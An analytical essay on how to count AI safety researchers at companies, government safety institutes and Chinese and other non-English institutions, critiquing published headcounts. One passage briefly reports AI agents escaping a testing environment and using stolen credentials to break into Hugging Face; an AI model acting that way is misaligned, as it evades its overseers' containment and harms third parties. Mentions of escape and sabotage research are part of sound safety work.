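*Content-abuse teams* stop customers from using models for purposes such as fraud or making sexual images of children. Their work is on AI safety if safety means preventing harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose. Most of it is not research, because reviewing and closing a suspicious account produces no knowledge that others can use. But a team member who develops a way to detect misuse that existing filters miss is doing research. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar line, since it had a team with "Safeguards Research" in its name.

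*Security engineers* are harder to classify because their status depends on what they protect. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model could count as AI safety, while protecting the payroll system does not. Some security work now overlaps with the control of AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An engineer who investigates how agents escape and designs a new kind of barrier is a safety researcher even under Silva's narrow definition. One who installs barriers that others designed belongs with technical support.

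People who do *alignment training for products* are hard to classify because the same training can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Customers want a chatbot that follows instructions, and so do researchers who worry about losing control of AI. But shaping a model's behaviour is not always safety work. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in 2026, warned that the company was optimizing its models for engagement at the expense of users' welfare. Anyone counting safety researchers therefore needs to know what each person was trying to achieve. Someone who spent the year finding out why a model flatters its users, and how to stop it, is a safety researcher whatever her team is called, unlike someone who used an established training method to make the model's tone friendlier.

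Olson considers it a sign of low investment that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", an 84-page guide to how its model, Claude, should behave. But other people have to train Claude to follow the guide and test whether it does. They may work on teams that train the product, where a search for safety staff would easily miss them.

The last group is *product engineers who change jobs inside the company*. In 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 of them to work on security, reliability and privacy. Adding all 150 to the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic would more than double the total, to about 269. But reliability can mean keeping a website running, and ETO leaves most privacy research out of AI safety. Of those who moved to security, only the ones who had to find out something new would count as researchers. Depending on the rule, the move could add anywhere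 from almost nobody to all 150. A search of profiles might miss the move, since engineers who keep their old title need not update their profiles.

### What a company would have to disclose

Publishing a single number would not resolve the disagreement between Olson and the companies, because each side could define "safety staff" to suit its argument. The table shows what a hypothetical company might publish instead.

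| Main work | People on 30 June | FTEs over the year | Researchers on 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and control | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Preventing misuse by customers | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Security of models and agents | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Part-time safety work in product and training teams | 120 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 270 | 135 |

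A critic could say that the company has 80 researchers in its alignment and testing teams. A search like Glass.ai's, if it found everyone, would count the 280 people in the first four rows, and the company might prefer to claim 400. All three figures would be correct, and a reader could see how they are related. The fifth row would also show that embedded safety work in this company involves 120 people but amounts to only 30 FTEs, about a ninth of the total.

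The figures would need a written rule for each row, separate totals for permanent staff, fellows and contractors, and the same reference date every year. When a company changes a rule, it should also recalculate the previous year's figures. Otherwise it could report that its safety staff had doubled when it had only moved engineers between departments or renamed their work.

Someone outside the company would have to check the numbers. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them in the company. They could compare the table with personnel records and interview a sample of staff without publishing any names. A company that sells shares to the public could also include the table in its official filings, where a false statement can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to prepare for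 a share sale, describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Investors could judge that commitment better with a yearly breakdown of staff.

Companies could also report how many internal safety studies they complete each year and how many they publish. If a company completed 60 and published 20, users of a paper database would know that it contained a third of the company's studies. They would still need to know how many of the people who worked on the other 40 had published something else.

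## Employees of government AI safety institutes

Governments disclose a little more than companies about how many people they employ to work on AI safety, but too little for a reliable count. A *government AI safety institute* is a state body that tests advanced AI models or studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain set one up in 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India have them too.

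The British AI Security Institute says on its website that it evaluates the risks of AI to national security and public safety, develops safeguards, and informs policymakers. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models. The European Union's AI Office can also test models, but it is mainly a regulator. According to the European Commission, the office can demand information from companies and impose sanctions on them.

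### Why the usual sources miss their staff

People who compile lists of organizations have to guess how many staff the institutes have, as they do with the companies. On its About page, the AI Security Institute names its leaders but lists everyone else by category, such as "technical staff". Publication databases don't help when an institute issues a report in its own name, because there are no individual authors to count. Civil servants who handle secret material may also be less likely to post on public forums or answer a community survey.

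Some of the work is also secret. NIST says its centre leads *unclassified* evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and staff at other agencies who do classified evaluations are unlikely to list that work on LinkedIn.

Secondees and visitors are easy to miss or to count twice. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements as an alternative to a federal job. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress he wants experts to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A professor who spends a year at CAISI as a guest may stay on her university's website and never appear among the centre's employees. One person can also hold several posts, and would be counted more than once if the posts were added up. Jade Leung was the British institute's chief technology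 officer while advising the prime minister on AI, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced two new posts for her, one at the institute and one with a government taskforce.

### Official figures and McAleese's estimates

The table compares the latest official figures with the first version of McAleese's 2025 estimates.

| Body | Official total | Official breakdown | Date of official figure | McAleese 2025, FTEs |
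|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None found | Over 100 technical; no figure for policy staff | Undated, probably between September 2025 and September 2026 | 50 technical, 25 governance |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | None found | None found | – | 10 governance |
| EU AI Office | Over 140 | Over 40 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | 2026, before August | 50 governance |
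| Institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India | None found | None found | – | No rows |

"None found" doesn't mean that a body keeps its figure secret. The figure may appear in a budget document, or in a language other than English. The EU's latest figure comes from a commissioner's reply to a member of the European Parliament, quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Anyone counting employees should leave such cells blank rather than enter zero.

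The British figure is undated, but the About page that gives it lists Adam Beaumont as interim director, a post he took in September 2025, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The page predates the institute's present leadership, since de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors in November 2026. It still gives Leung her old title, so the text is probably older than her appointment that September. On another page of the same site, the AI Security Institute claims only "over 30 technical staff" next to news items from February 2026, so a reader could easily take 30 for the current figure.

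McAleese's 50 technical FTEs for the British institute were the largest entry in his technical table. The official figure is at least twice as high, and growth since September 2025 may explain part of the difference. The institute also counts people rather than FTEs, and McAleese might have left out some of its technical staff because their work has little to do with existential risk. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025) lists criminal misuse among the institute's subjects, alongside cyber and chemical-biological risks and autonomous systems. Replacing McAleese's 50 with 100 would raise his technical total by 8%, from 620 to 670.

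McAleese's count of 50 people at the EU AI Office seems to leave out a large part of the staff. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* gives more than 100 experts one year after the launch in June 2024. He had good reason to leave people out, because only one of the office's six units is called "AI Safety". According to EUbusiness, another works on uses of AI such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and a third promotes the adoption of AI. Counting all 140 staff would add 90 people to his non-technical total of 489, and many of those 90 have nothing to do with safety. His 50 is close to the 40 or so people in the safety unit, although some lawyers in the regulation unit may belong in the count too.

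McAleese's figure of 10 for the American centre is the hardest to check. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that the British institute had "more than three times" the centre's staff. The centre therefore had fewer than 25 people if McAleese's British total of 75 was right, or fewer than 50 if the British institute had grown to 150. According to FedScoop, the centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, which would pay for 40 people at an assumed $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. McAleese's figure is within these limits but looks low. He also put all 10 people under governance, although testing models is technical work and NIST has advertised for an AI research scientist at the centre.

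McAleese's first version makes a more definite error by having no row for the institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada or India, so it counts none of their staff unless he included some of them under another employer. His British, American and EU rows add up to 135 FTEs, or 12% of his total of 1,109.

All of these figures may soon be out of date. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor companies. NIST (2026) plans to raise the American centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million for the British institute in October 2026. But new money and posts should add to the count only once people have started work, and that includes the EU's 38. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes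 the office's difficulty in building its team to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states.

### Testers, regulators, security staff and grant holders

In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre kept testing models internally and working with other agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt may not have been complete, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But in November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

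The halt doesn't change who is a researcher, because research doesn't have to be published. An evaluator who was devising a new test for sabotage by AI agents in May was still a researcher in July if she carried on with it. A count based on publications would drop her, and anyone relying on it might conclude that the centre had shrunk.

The EU AI Office spent the year before August 2026 helping companies comply with the AI Act, receiving information from them and discussing technical questions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). On 2 August it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. An official who spent the spring working out how to measure a model's hacking ability would count as a researcher for that period, but if she spent the autumn preparing a fine, she would then belong under "other AI safety work". The 40 people in the safety unit are therefore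 not all researchers, even if most have technical backgrounds.

This distinction will matter more if the office grows. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organization Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about 120 more than the 40 in the safety unit. Counting them would raise McAleese's non-technical total by a quarter, even if none of them did research. The British institute does not currently raise this problem. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, Lloyd described its work as scientific research.

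Intelligence and defence staff are harder still to count. NIST says its centre develops and conducts evaluations with the Department of Defense and the intelligence community, among others. An intelligence officer who searches a foreign model for backdoors does much the same work as a NIST employee who does so, so if the NIST employee belongs in the target population, the officer does too. But many people in these agencies use AI for other purposes. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relayed a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's model Mythos for offensive hacking, possibly with help from several Anthropic staff at the agency. If the report is right, those staff work at a security agency for a company on every list of safety organizations, but helping with offensive hacking isn't safety research. Outsiders can't tell which classified staff do safety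 research, so a counter can only state that the total leaves classified staff out.

Academics on government grants are easier to find, but they can be counted twice, once as academics and once as institute staff. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which had £27 million in total funding, or at most £450,000 per grant on average. If each grant paid for one or two full-time researchers, the project would support 60 to 120 FTEs, about as many as the institute's own technical staff. These researchers belong only in the count of academics, with the institute recorded as their funder. The staff who choose and manage the grants belong in the institute's row, but not as researchers.

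### When the name changes and the work does not

On 14 February 2025 Britain announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The minister responsible, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. An evaluator testing whether models could help make a chemical weapon had the same job after the announcement, but anyone who found organizations by searching for "safety" in their names would have missed her and the rest of the institute.

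When the institute dropped "safety" from its name, it also removed bias, copyright and freedom of speech from its focus, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). Suppose a researcher there moved from studying bias in language models to studying their use in cybercrime. Silva would usually have classed the earlier work as ethics and would probably class the new work as safety, so a narrow count would include the researcher only after the move. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would include her throughout.

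The American body has changed its name twice. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In March 2026 a slide from NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it, including the adoption of AI across the American economy and competition with China. Only two, the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries, sound like safety work. Someone counting safety researchers by this list might exclude most of the staff. Yet two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing and researching frontier models, as it had since the Biden administration, and it still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. Their account, though anonymous, is better evidence of what the staff do than a list of priorities.

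By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows an executive order that required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Under Marine Corps guidance to its staff, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. A search for "AI safety" could now miss relevant pages on federal websites, including NIST's general page on its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017). The new term can also lead a count to include the wrong people. The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is the military's existing AI office, with the same programmes as before, but its name may suggest that it studies the dangers of machines cleverer than people.

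Moving people between offices can affect a count in the same way as renaming an office. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. If the centre had only 10 staff, as McAleese reported, its count would fall by 30%, even if the three went on overseeing the same tests. In Britain, Computer Weekly reported that the government is replacing the department that contains the AI Security Institute. A list arranged by department could therefore omit the institute or include it twice.

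To avoid these errors, someone counting researchers can keep one record for each body, with all its names and parent departments and the dates they changed. They can then add or remove staff only when there is evidence that their duties have changed. If the only evidence is a new mandate, they should keep the old classification, mark it as unconfirmed, and look for job advertisements or recent projects that show what the staff now do.

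## Researchers in China and others who publish outside English

Organizations in China account for about 4% of the field in McAleese's 2025 tables but 12% of the safety articles in ETO's data. Five rows in the first version of his tables appear to list Chinese organizations.

| Row in McAleese's 2025 tables | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence | 12 |
| Yaodong Yang's group | 10 |
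| China AI Safety and Development Association | 10 |
| Concordia AI | 8 |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 5 |
| Total | 45 of 1,109 |

ETO lists 6,772 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an organization in China, and 11,829 with at least one at an American organization. Chinese output grew by 365%, compared with 66% for American output. If both countries grew at steady rates, China produced about 2,100 articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500, a narrower gap than in the six-year totals.

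The two measures would differ even if both were accurate, because McAleese estimated labour, while ETO counts articles and defines safety research much more broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that Chinese researchers concentrate more on computer vision and robotics than American researchers do. Making a vision system robust counts as safety research for ETO but probably not for McAleese, so a narrower definition might remove more Chinese articles than American ones.

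From 2017 to 2022, organizations in China had authors on 25% of all AI articles but, even under ETO's definition, only about half that share of safety articles. But the Chinese safety articles are about as likely to be highly cited as the American ones. About 14% from each country are among the most-cited tenth for their year.

Many Chinese groups study the safety of the most advanced models but have no row in McAleese's tables, so definitions and units can't explain the whole gap. Most of these groups work in places that a list of safety organizations is likely to miss.

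### Universities, state laboratories and companies

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. Concordia AI included only research on large models and on AI for science, and acknowledged that this left out many safety papers about smaller models. The average rose from 6 papers a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 a month in the next six.

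Concordia then used the papers to find research groups. It listed a group if at least one member was among the last two or three authors on three or more papers, because the last authors on a machine-learning paper have usually guided the work. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, such as Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. The list also included the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and teams at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Microsoft Research Asia. Concordia's previous list, from October 2023, had 13 groups but used a lower threshold, so the number of groups fell even though the monthly number of papers more than doubled.

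Only Yang's group, at Peking University, seems to have its own row in McAleese's tables. Nine other groups remain after excluding ByteDance's, whose safety researchers worked in the United States. If each of the nine also had 10 FTEs, adding them would raise the Chinese rows from 45 FTEs to 135, and China's share of the enlarged total to 11%. The 10 FTEs per group are only an assumption, but the example shows how much a few missing groups could matter.

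Concordia's monthly paper counts have risen sharply since then. Concordia AI released its 2026 edition, with an interactive website, in July. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about a two-week trip that month, Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. The podcast's notes describe this as a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023, but Concordia's earlier average of 6 a month for much of 2023 implies a rise of eight to ten times.

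At the 2026 rate, Chinese researchers would produce 600 to 720 of these papers a year. If each paper takes between a quarter of a working year and a full year, as assumed earlier for conference papers, that would be 150 to 720 FTEs. Even the lower figure is more than three times McAleese's 45, although his tables are from a year earlier. However, co-authors outside China do some of the work, and Concordia includes subjects such as watermarking and deepfake detection, which McAleese might leave out.

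Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, found that universities do most of this research and that China has no real equivalent of the American non-profits from which much of the field grew. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 newsletter article, gives some reasons. Chinese law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and foreign non-profits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Donors in China gave about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and they mostly support established causes such as health and education. The writer, who has lived in Beijing, says that Chinese graduates who care about AI risk can find few full-time jobs outside underfunded doctoral programmes.

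An organization-based count misses a larger share of safety researchers where more of them work at universities, and this affects China more than other countries. Suppose a list includes half of the people at safety organizations but only a tenth of the academics. Country A has 60 safety researchers at such organizations and 40 at universities, while country B has 10 and 90. The list includes 34 people in country A and 14 in country B, although each has 100. Correcting both totals by the same factor would still make country B appear to have less than half as many researchers as country A.

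The shortage of full-time jobs also means some of the difference between the two measures may be real. If part-time safety work is more common in China than in the United States, China's true share of FTEs would be lower than its share of papers.

Tsinghua has no row in McAleese's tables, although ETO now ranks it second in the world for safety articles, with 588, behind Carnegie Mellon, and first for highly cited ones. In July 2026 the university opened an AI safety hub, whose speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as models. McAleese counts both of those. Labenz attended the launch and could find no English-language coverage of it, so someone who relied on English news would miss the hub.

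The state-backed laboratories are hard to count because safety is only one of their functions. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, observed that safety was not Shanghai AI Laboratory's stated focus, although the laboratory had built a widely used platform for evaluating models. ChinaTalk reports that the laboratory produces about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database and has a safety programme, but also trains its own models. Anyone including it in a count would need to estimate the share of its researchers who work on safety, as for any other mixed organization.

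An organization can also have "safety" in its name without doing much. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported at the end of 2024 that the city governments of Shanghai and Beijing had both set up AI safety and governance laboratories that year. No news of the Shanghai laboratory's work had appeared since its launch in July. Anyone who assumed it had a typical number of staff would have been guessing.

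Company staff in China are at least as hard to see as those in America. Tencent had authors on 162 safety articles in ETO's data, Alibaba on 125 and Baidu on 76, yet none of the three is among the Chinese rows in McAleese's tables. The companies disclose little about their testing. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and could match published safety results to only 31 of them. The companies may have tested the others privately, so the figure is better evidence of how much they disclose than of how many people do the testing.

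### Counting the staff of a network

McAleese gives the China AI Safety and Development Association 10 FTEs. Its backers describe it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the association through interviews and Chinese-language documents, four months after it launched in Paris. They found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and doesn't seem to test models itself.

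The association links existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. As far as Singer and colleagues could tell, it had no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. In October 2026, ChinaTalk still described it as a network of people with jobs at its member institutions.

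A network can employ staff directly, for instance in a secretariat. Singer and colleagues thought some of the Tsinghua experts might join a secretariat if the association ever set one up. Until it does, a staff table should list zero staff for the association and count its experts at the institutions that employ them. If ten experts each gave the association a tenth of their time, they would supply 1 FTE rather than 10, and their employers' totals would already include it.

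Replacing the 10 with zero reduces the Chinese rows to 35 FTEs, or 3.2% of the total. That corrects the row but probably makes the national total less accurate. Most of the association's members have no rows of their own, so the mistaken 10 may have partly made up for their missing staff. Anyone who removes the association should also add the relevant staff at its members.

People who count researchers should also check for anyone listed more than once. Singer and colleagues describe Zeng Yi as one of the people involved in building the association. He is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so adding up the experts at all three organizations would count him three times.

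Someone who counts organizations only by their English names could also list the association twice, or treat two different bodies as one. In Chinese, the association is called a "network" (网络), and "development" comes before "safety" in its name. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the launch, also called it a network in an English newspaper article. Zeng had presented a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and later that year several websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute.

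### What 安全 covers

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so 人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". In English-language discussions of AI, safety usually concerns the harm a system may do through accidents or misuse, while security concerns protecting the system from attack. A count of safety researchers may therefore include people who protect company data if the Chinese term is translated as "AI safety", or leave out people who study whether a model deceives its users if it is translated as "AI security".

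In its 2024 edition, Concordia chose what to include by subject. It left out protecting data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the buildings where companies develop AI. It kept the use of AI in cyberattacks and models' resistance to hostile inputs, because it considered these safety problems too. Where a Chinese document was ambiguous, Concordia translated the term as "AI safety/security". In *ChinAI #343*, Ding did the same in the title of his translation of a 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank.

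Chinese institutions often handle AI safety and AI security together. The national committee for cybersecurity standards has a working group on 人工智能安全, and AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, lists the group's leaders. The chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and has called for anticipating the risks of frontier models. One vice-chair comes from the national computer emergency response team, another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a third from a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. The committee's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents and the protection of personal data. The group is more than a cybersecurity body, but not everyone who works with it is a safety researcher.

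In China, "AI safety" can include controlling political content, which English-speaking counters may not expect. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to evaluate their services, and Singer and colleagues say these evaluations focus on preventing politically sensitive content. Someone who checks whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects may therefore describe her work as AI safety. CAICT and other state-backed groups test both for output that the government considers harmful to the national image and for dangerous capabilities, such as helping users make hazardous chemicals.

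A count based on existential risk would include the chemistry tests and leave out the political ones. The decision is harder under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, because the person counting has to judge whether forbidden political speech is a harm. That person can record political content as a separate topic and leave it out of the main total, which also keeps people who do both kinds of testing in the count.

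Labenz thinks Chinese companies care about more than political content. On his visit, people talked constantly about AI agents acting on their own, and managers at one large company insisted that they worried about biological and chemical weapons. These are statements to a visitor, and they don't show how many staff work on the problems. Concordia's 2024 edition is better evidence because it describes published tests of whether models seek power or would help with cyberattacks.

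Many people also sell "safety" as a commercial service. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who help companies get onto the government's list of approved AI products, which includes more than 6,000 companies. Filling in a client's forms is not research under the OECD's rules. But a firm that also devises new tests may employ researchers, so a firm's name isn't enough to decide whether to count its staff.

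### What English-language sources miss

ETO leaves out articles published solely in Chinese and warns that this could affect its figures for China, but it doesn't estimate how many articles are missing. An article written in Chinese may still qualify if the journal prints an English title and abstract.

The gap is probably smallest for technical research on language models, because its main conferences accept papers in English. It is probably larger for law, policy and standards, where the readers are Chinese officials and companies. CAICT's reports on AI safety and security, for instance, reach English readers through translations such as Ding's. An English-language database may omit most of China's governance researchers but include a fair share of its technical ones. If so, applying one correction factor to both groups would give the wrong ratio between them.

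ETO's country figures are also incomplete because some articles lack information about where their authors work. The figures for the ten leading countries add up to 31,796 articles, with some international papers counted more than once. ETO's total is about 56,000, so at least 23,000 articles have no author recorded in any of the ten countries. That is more than the Chinese and American figures combined. Some of these articles come from other countries, and others have no recorded location. If locations are missing equally often everywhere, every country's true share is higher than the table shows.

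ETO's editions are also hard to compare. Its earlier post attributed 30% of 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, to American organizations. Its current table lists 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, even though that period swaps a low-output year, 2018, for a high-output one, 2024. ETO must have changed its data or its way of identifying articles. China's share is 12% in both editions, so a reader comparing them might wrongly conclude that American research had fallen and Chinese research had not changed.

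Community surveys probably reach even fewer people in China, although there seem to be no published counts of Chinese respondents. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post, reports that the Chinese forums on AI safety and effective altruism consist mostly of expatriates and people outside China, who write mainly in English. This is one person's impression, but it fits with what a Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety told Labenz. The professor said his colleagues don't discuss their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch, and he seemed surprised that Americans do. A survey posted on Western forums could easily miss him and his colleagues.

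Translating the questionnaire into Chinese would help only if the people who receive it already belong to the community. Sending it to researchers who have published Chinese safety papers would reach more of the right people and let whoever is counting calculate a response rate.

### Workplace, nationality and language

"Chinese researchers" can mean people who work in China, people with Chinese nationality, or people who publish in Chinese. These meanings are easy to mix up. For example, ETO's table counts articles by the country of the author's organization and contains no information about citizenship, but its notes warn that some articles lack information about author "nationality".

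The four researchers below are invented.

| Researcher | Works in China | Chinese national | In ETO's figure for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at Berkeley who publishes in English | No | Yes | No |
| German professor at Tsinghua who publishes in English | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen at a Beijing think tank who publishes only in Chinese | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen at ByteDance in California who publishes in English | No | Yes | Depends on where ETO places ByteDance |

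Two of the four work in China and three are Chinese nationals. ETO would count one or two of the four as working in China, and the only one it would certainly count is German. Such cases are realistic. A European professor is moving to Beijing to help lead Tsinghua's safety hub, and Concordia left ByteDance off its map of Chinese research groups because the relevant researchers were in the United States.

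Joint papers also make it harder to count research by country. According to MERICS's *AI entanglements*, Chinese and American researchers wrote 64,325 AI publications together between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as British and American researchers did. ETO counts a joint article for both countries, so its Chinese and American totals probably each include some work done mostly in the other country.

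Whether to count researchers by place of work, language or nationality depends on the purpose of the count. A funder who wants to open a research centre in Shanghai needs to know who works in China, while someone planning a Chinese-language course needs to know who reads Chinese. Place of work is usually the best measure of a country's capacity, because it shows where researchers contribute their labour. Guessing nationality from surnames is a poor substitute for asking, since it would count an American whose grandparents came from Guangdong as Chinese.

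### India, Japan, South Korea and other countries

India's growth in ETO's data is even more striking than China's. ETO lists 2,327 safety articles with an author at an Indian organization, and the yearly number rose 1,481% from 2019 to 2024. If that growth was steady, India produced about 1,000 articles in 2024 and ranked third in the world that year, ahead of Germany and Britain, which rank above it over the full six years.

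The Indian articles average 13 citations each, compared with 35.5 for the Chinese ones, partly because so many of the Indian articles are new. But only 4% of them are among the most-cited tenth for their year, a measure that already allows for age. Because ETO's definition is broad, many of the articles may apply familiar techniques to narrow systems. Better indexing of Indian journals could also have produced some of the growth. Reading a random sample of 100 articles would show how many meet a stricter definition. Until someone does that, it would be premature either to call India a leading country in AI safety or to leave it out.

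Japan ranks tenth with 931 articles, and its output grew by 130%. South Korea and Singapore are outside the top ten, so neither can have more than 931. They do better among the most-cited tenth of articles, where South Korea has 99 and Singapore has 165. At least 18% of Singapore's safety articles must therefore be in that tenth, a higher share than for China or the United States. A ranking by total output would miss a small but influential group of researchers in Singapore.

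Germany has 2,588 articles and France 1,159. The Technical University of Munich accounts for 340 of the German articles and Bosch, which supplies parts to carmakers, for 93. Some of Bosch's articles may be about self-driving cars, which McAleese excluded in 2022. German-speaking researchers also work in Austria and Switzerland, which are not in ETO's top ten, so Germany's figure does not represent the whole language area. France's figure likewise leaves out French-speaking Belgium, Quebec and West Africa.

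No country in Latin America or Africa appears in ETO's top ten, so ETO counts at most 931 articles for each. Brazil could have several hundred and still be absent from the table. Brazilian researchers' articles in Portuguese may be missing from the data altogether, and their articles in English may be among the thousands without a location. Anyone counting who can't check should write "not measured" for these regions rather than zero.

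### Searching in another language

The first step is to write search terms in the local language instead of translating the English phrase word for word. The table gives starting points for seven languages. Most of the terms, like 安全, use an everyday word that covers both safety and security.

| Language | Starting term for AI safety | Also covers security? | Where to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 人工智能安全 | Yes | CNKI, Wanfang |
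| Japanese | AIの安全性 | Usually not | CiNii Research, J-STAGE |
| Korean | AI 안전 | Usually not | Korea Citation Index |
| German | KI-Sicherheit | Yes | German National Library |
| French | sécurité de l'IA | Often | HAL |
| Spanish | seguridad de la IA | Yes | SciELO, Redalyc |
| Portuguese | segurança da IA | Yes | SciELO |

Anyone counting researchers should also search for narrower terms for subjects within the field. In Chinese these include 价值对齐 (value alignment), 可解释性 (interpretability), 越狱攻击 (jailbreak attacks) and 失控 (loss of control). Such searches find papers that never use the general term and return fewer papers on ordinary cybersecurity. African Journals Online covers work in English and French, although many researchers in Africa publish elsewhere.

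The person counting also needs to check the search results. Suppose a search of CNKI, a large database of Chinese journals and theses, returns 4,000 results, and two people who read Chinese label the same random 200 using the written scope definition. If they agree that 30 are about AI safety, the search has found roughly 600 safety documents. Their disagreements show which Chinese terms the definition needs to explain. Labelling machine-translated abstracts instead would bring back the original problem, because the translation program has to translate every 安全 as either "safety" or "security".

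Local and English-language lists can write the same person's name differently, so anyone combining them has to match names carefully. The researcher in McAleese's table is Yaodong Yang in the English order, YANG Yaodong in Concordia's report and 杨耀东 in Chinese. Many Chinese names also share one spelling in the Latin alphabet, so a matching name alone doesn't show that two entries are the same person. Checking the employer and a co-author or two usually settles it.

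People who know the local field can supply information that no database holds. A researcher in Beijing may know that a new institute has a website but no employees, or that a cybersecurity department has a team studying deceptive models. Asking several people at different kinds of institution works better than asking one, since a professor at Tsinghua will know more about university groups than about the staff of Tencent. Whoever is doing the count can show each of them the draft list and ask which groups are missing, which listed groups have no real staff, and who would know about the places they can't judge.

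## Checking a count and estimating whom it missed

Local experts can name groups missing from a draft list, but they can't say how many researchers nobody has thought of. Statisticians estimate that number from the overlap between lists or from what people know about their colleagues. It makes sense to check the list for errors first. McAleese's 2025 tables are good to practice on because he published every row and later corrected some.

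### Auditing the 2025 tables

The quickest checks are for duplicates and wrong sums. When a reader asked McAleese about two rows for Apart Research, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40, he agreed that they were a mistake. From the table alone, an outsider could conclude only that the total was probably 10 to 40 too high, depending on which row was wrong. The corrected version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has one row with 30 FTEs, so by McAleese's figures the original total was 20 too high.

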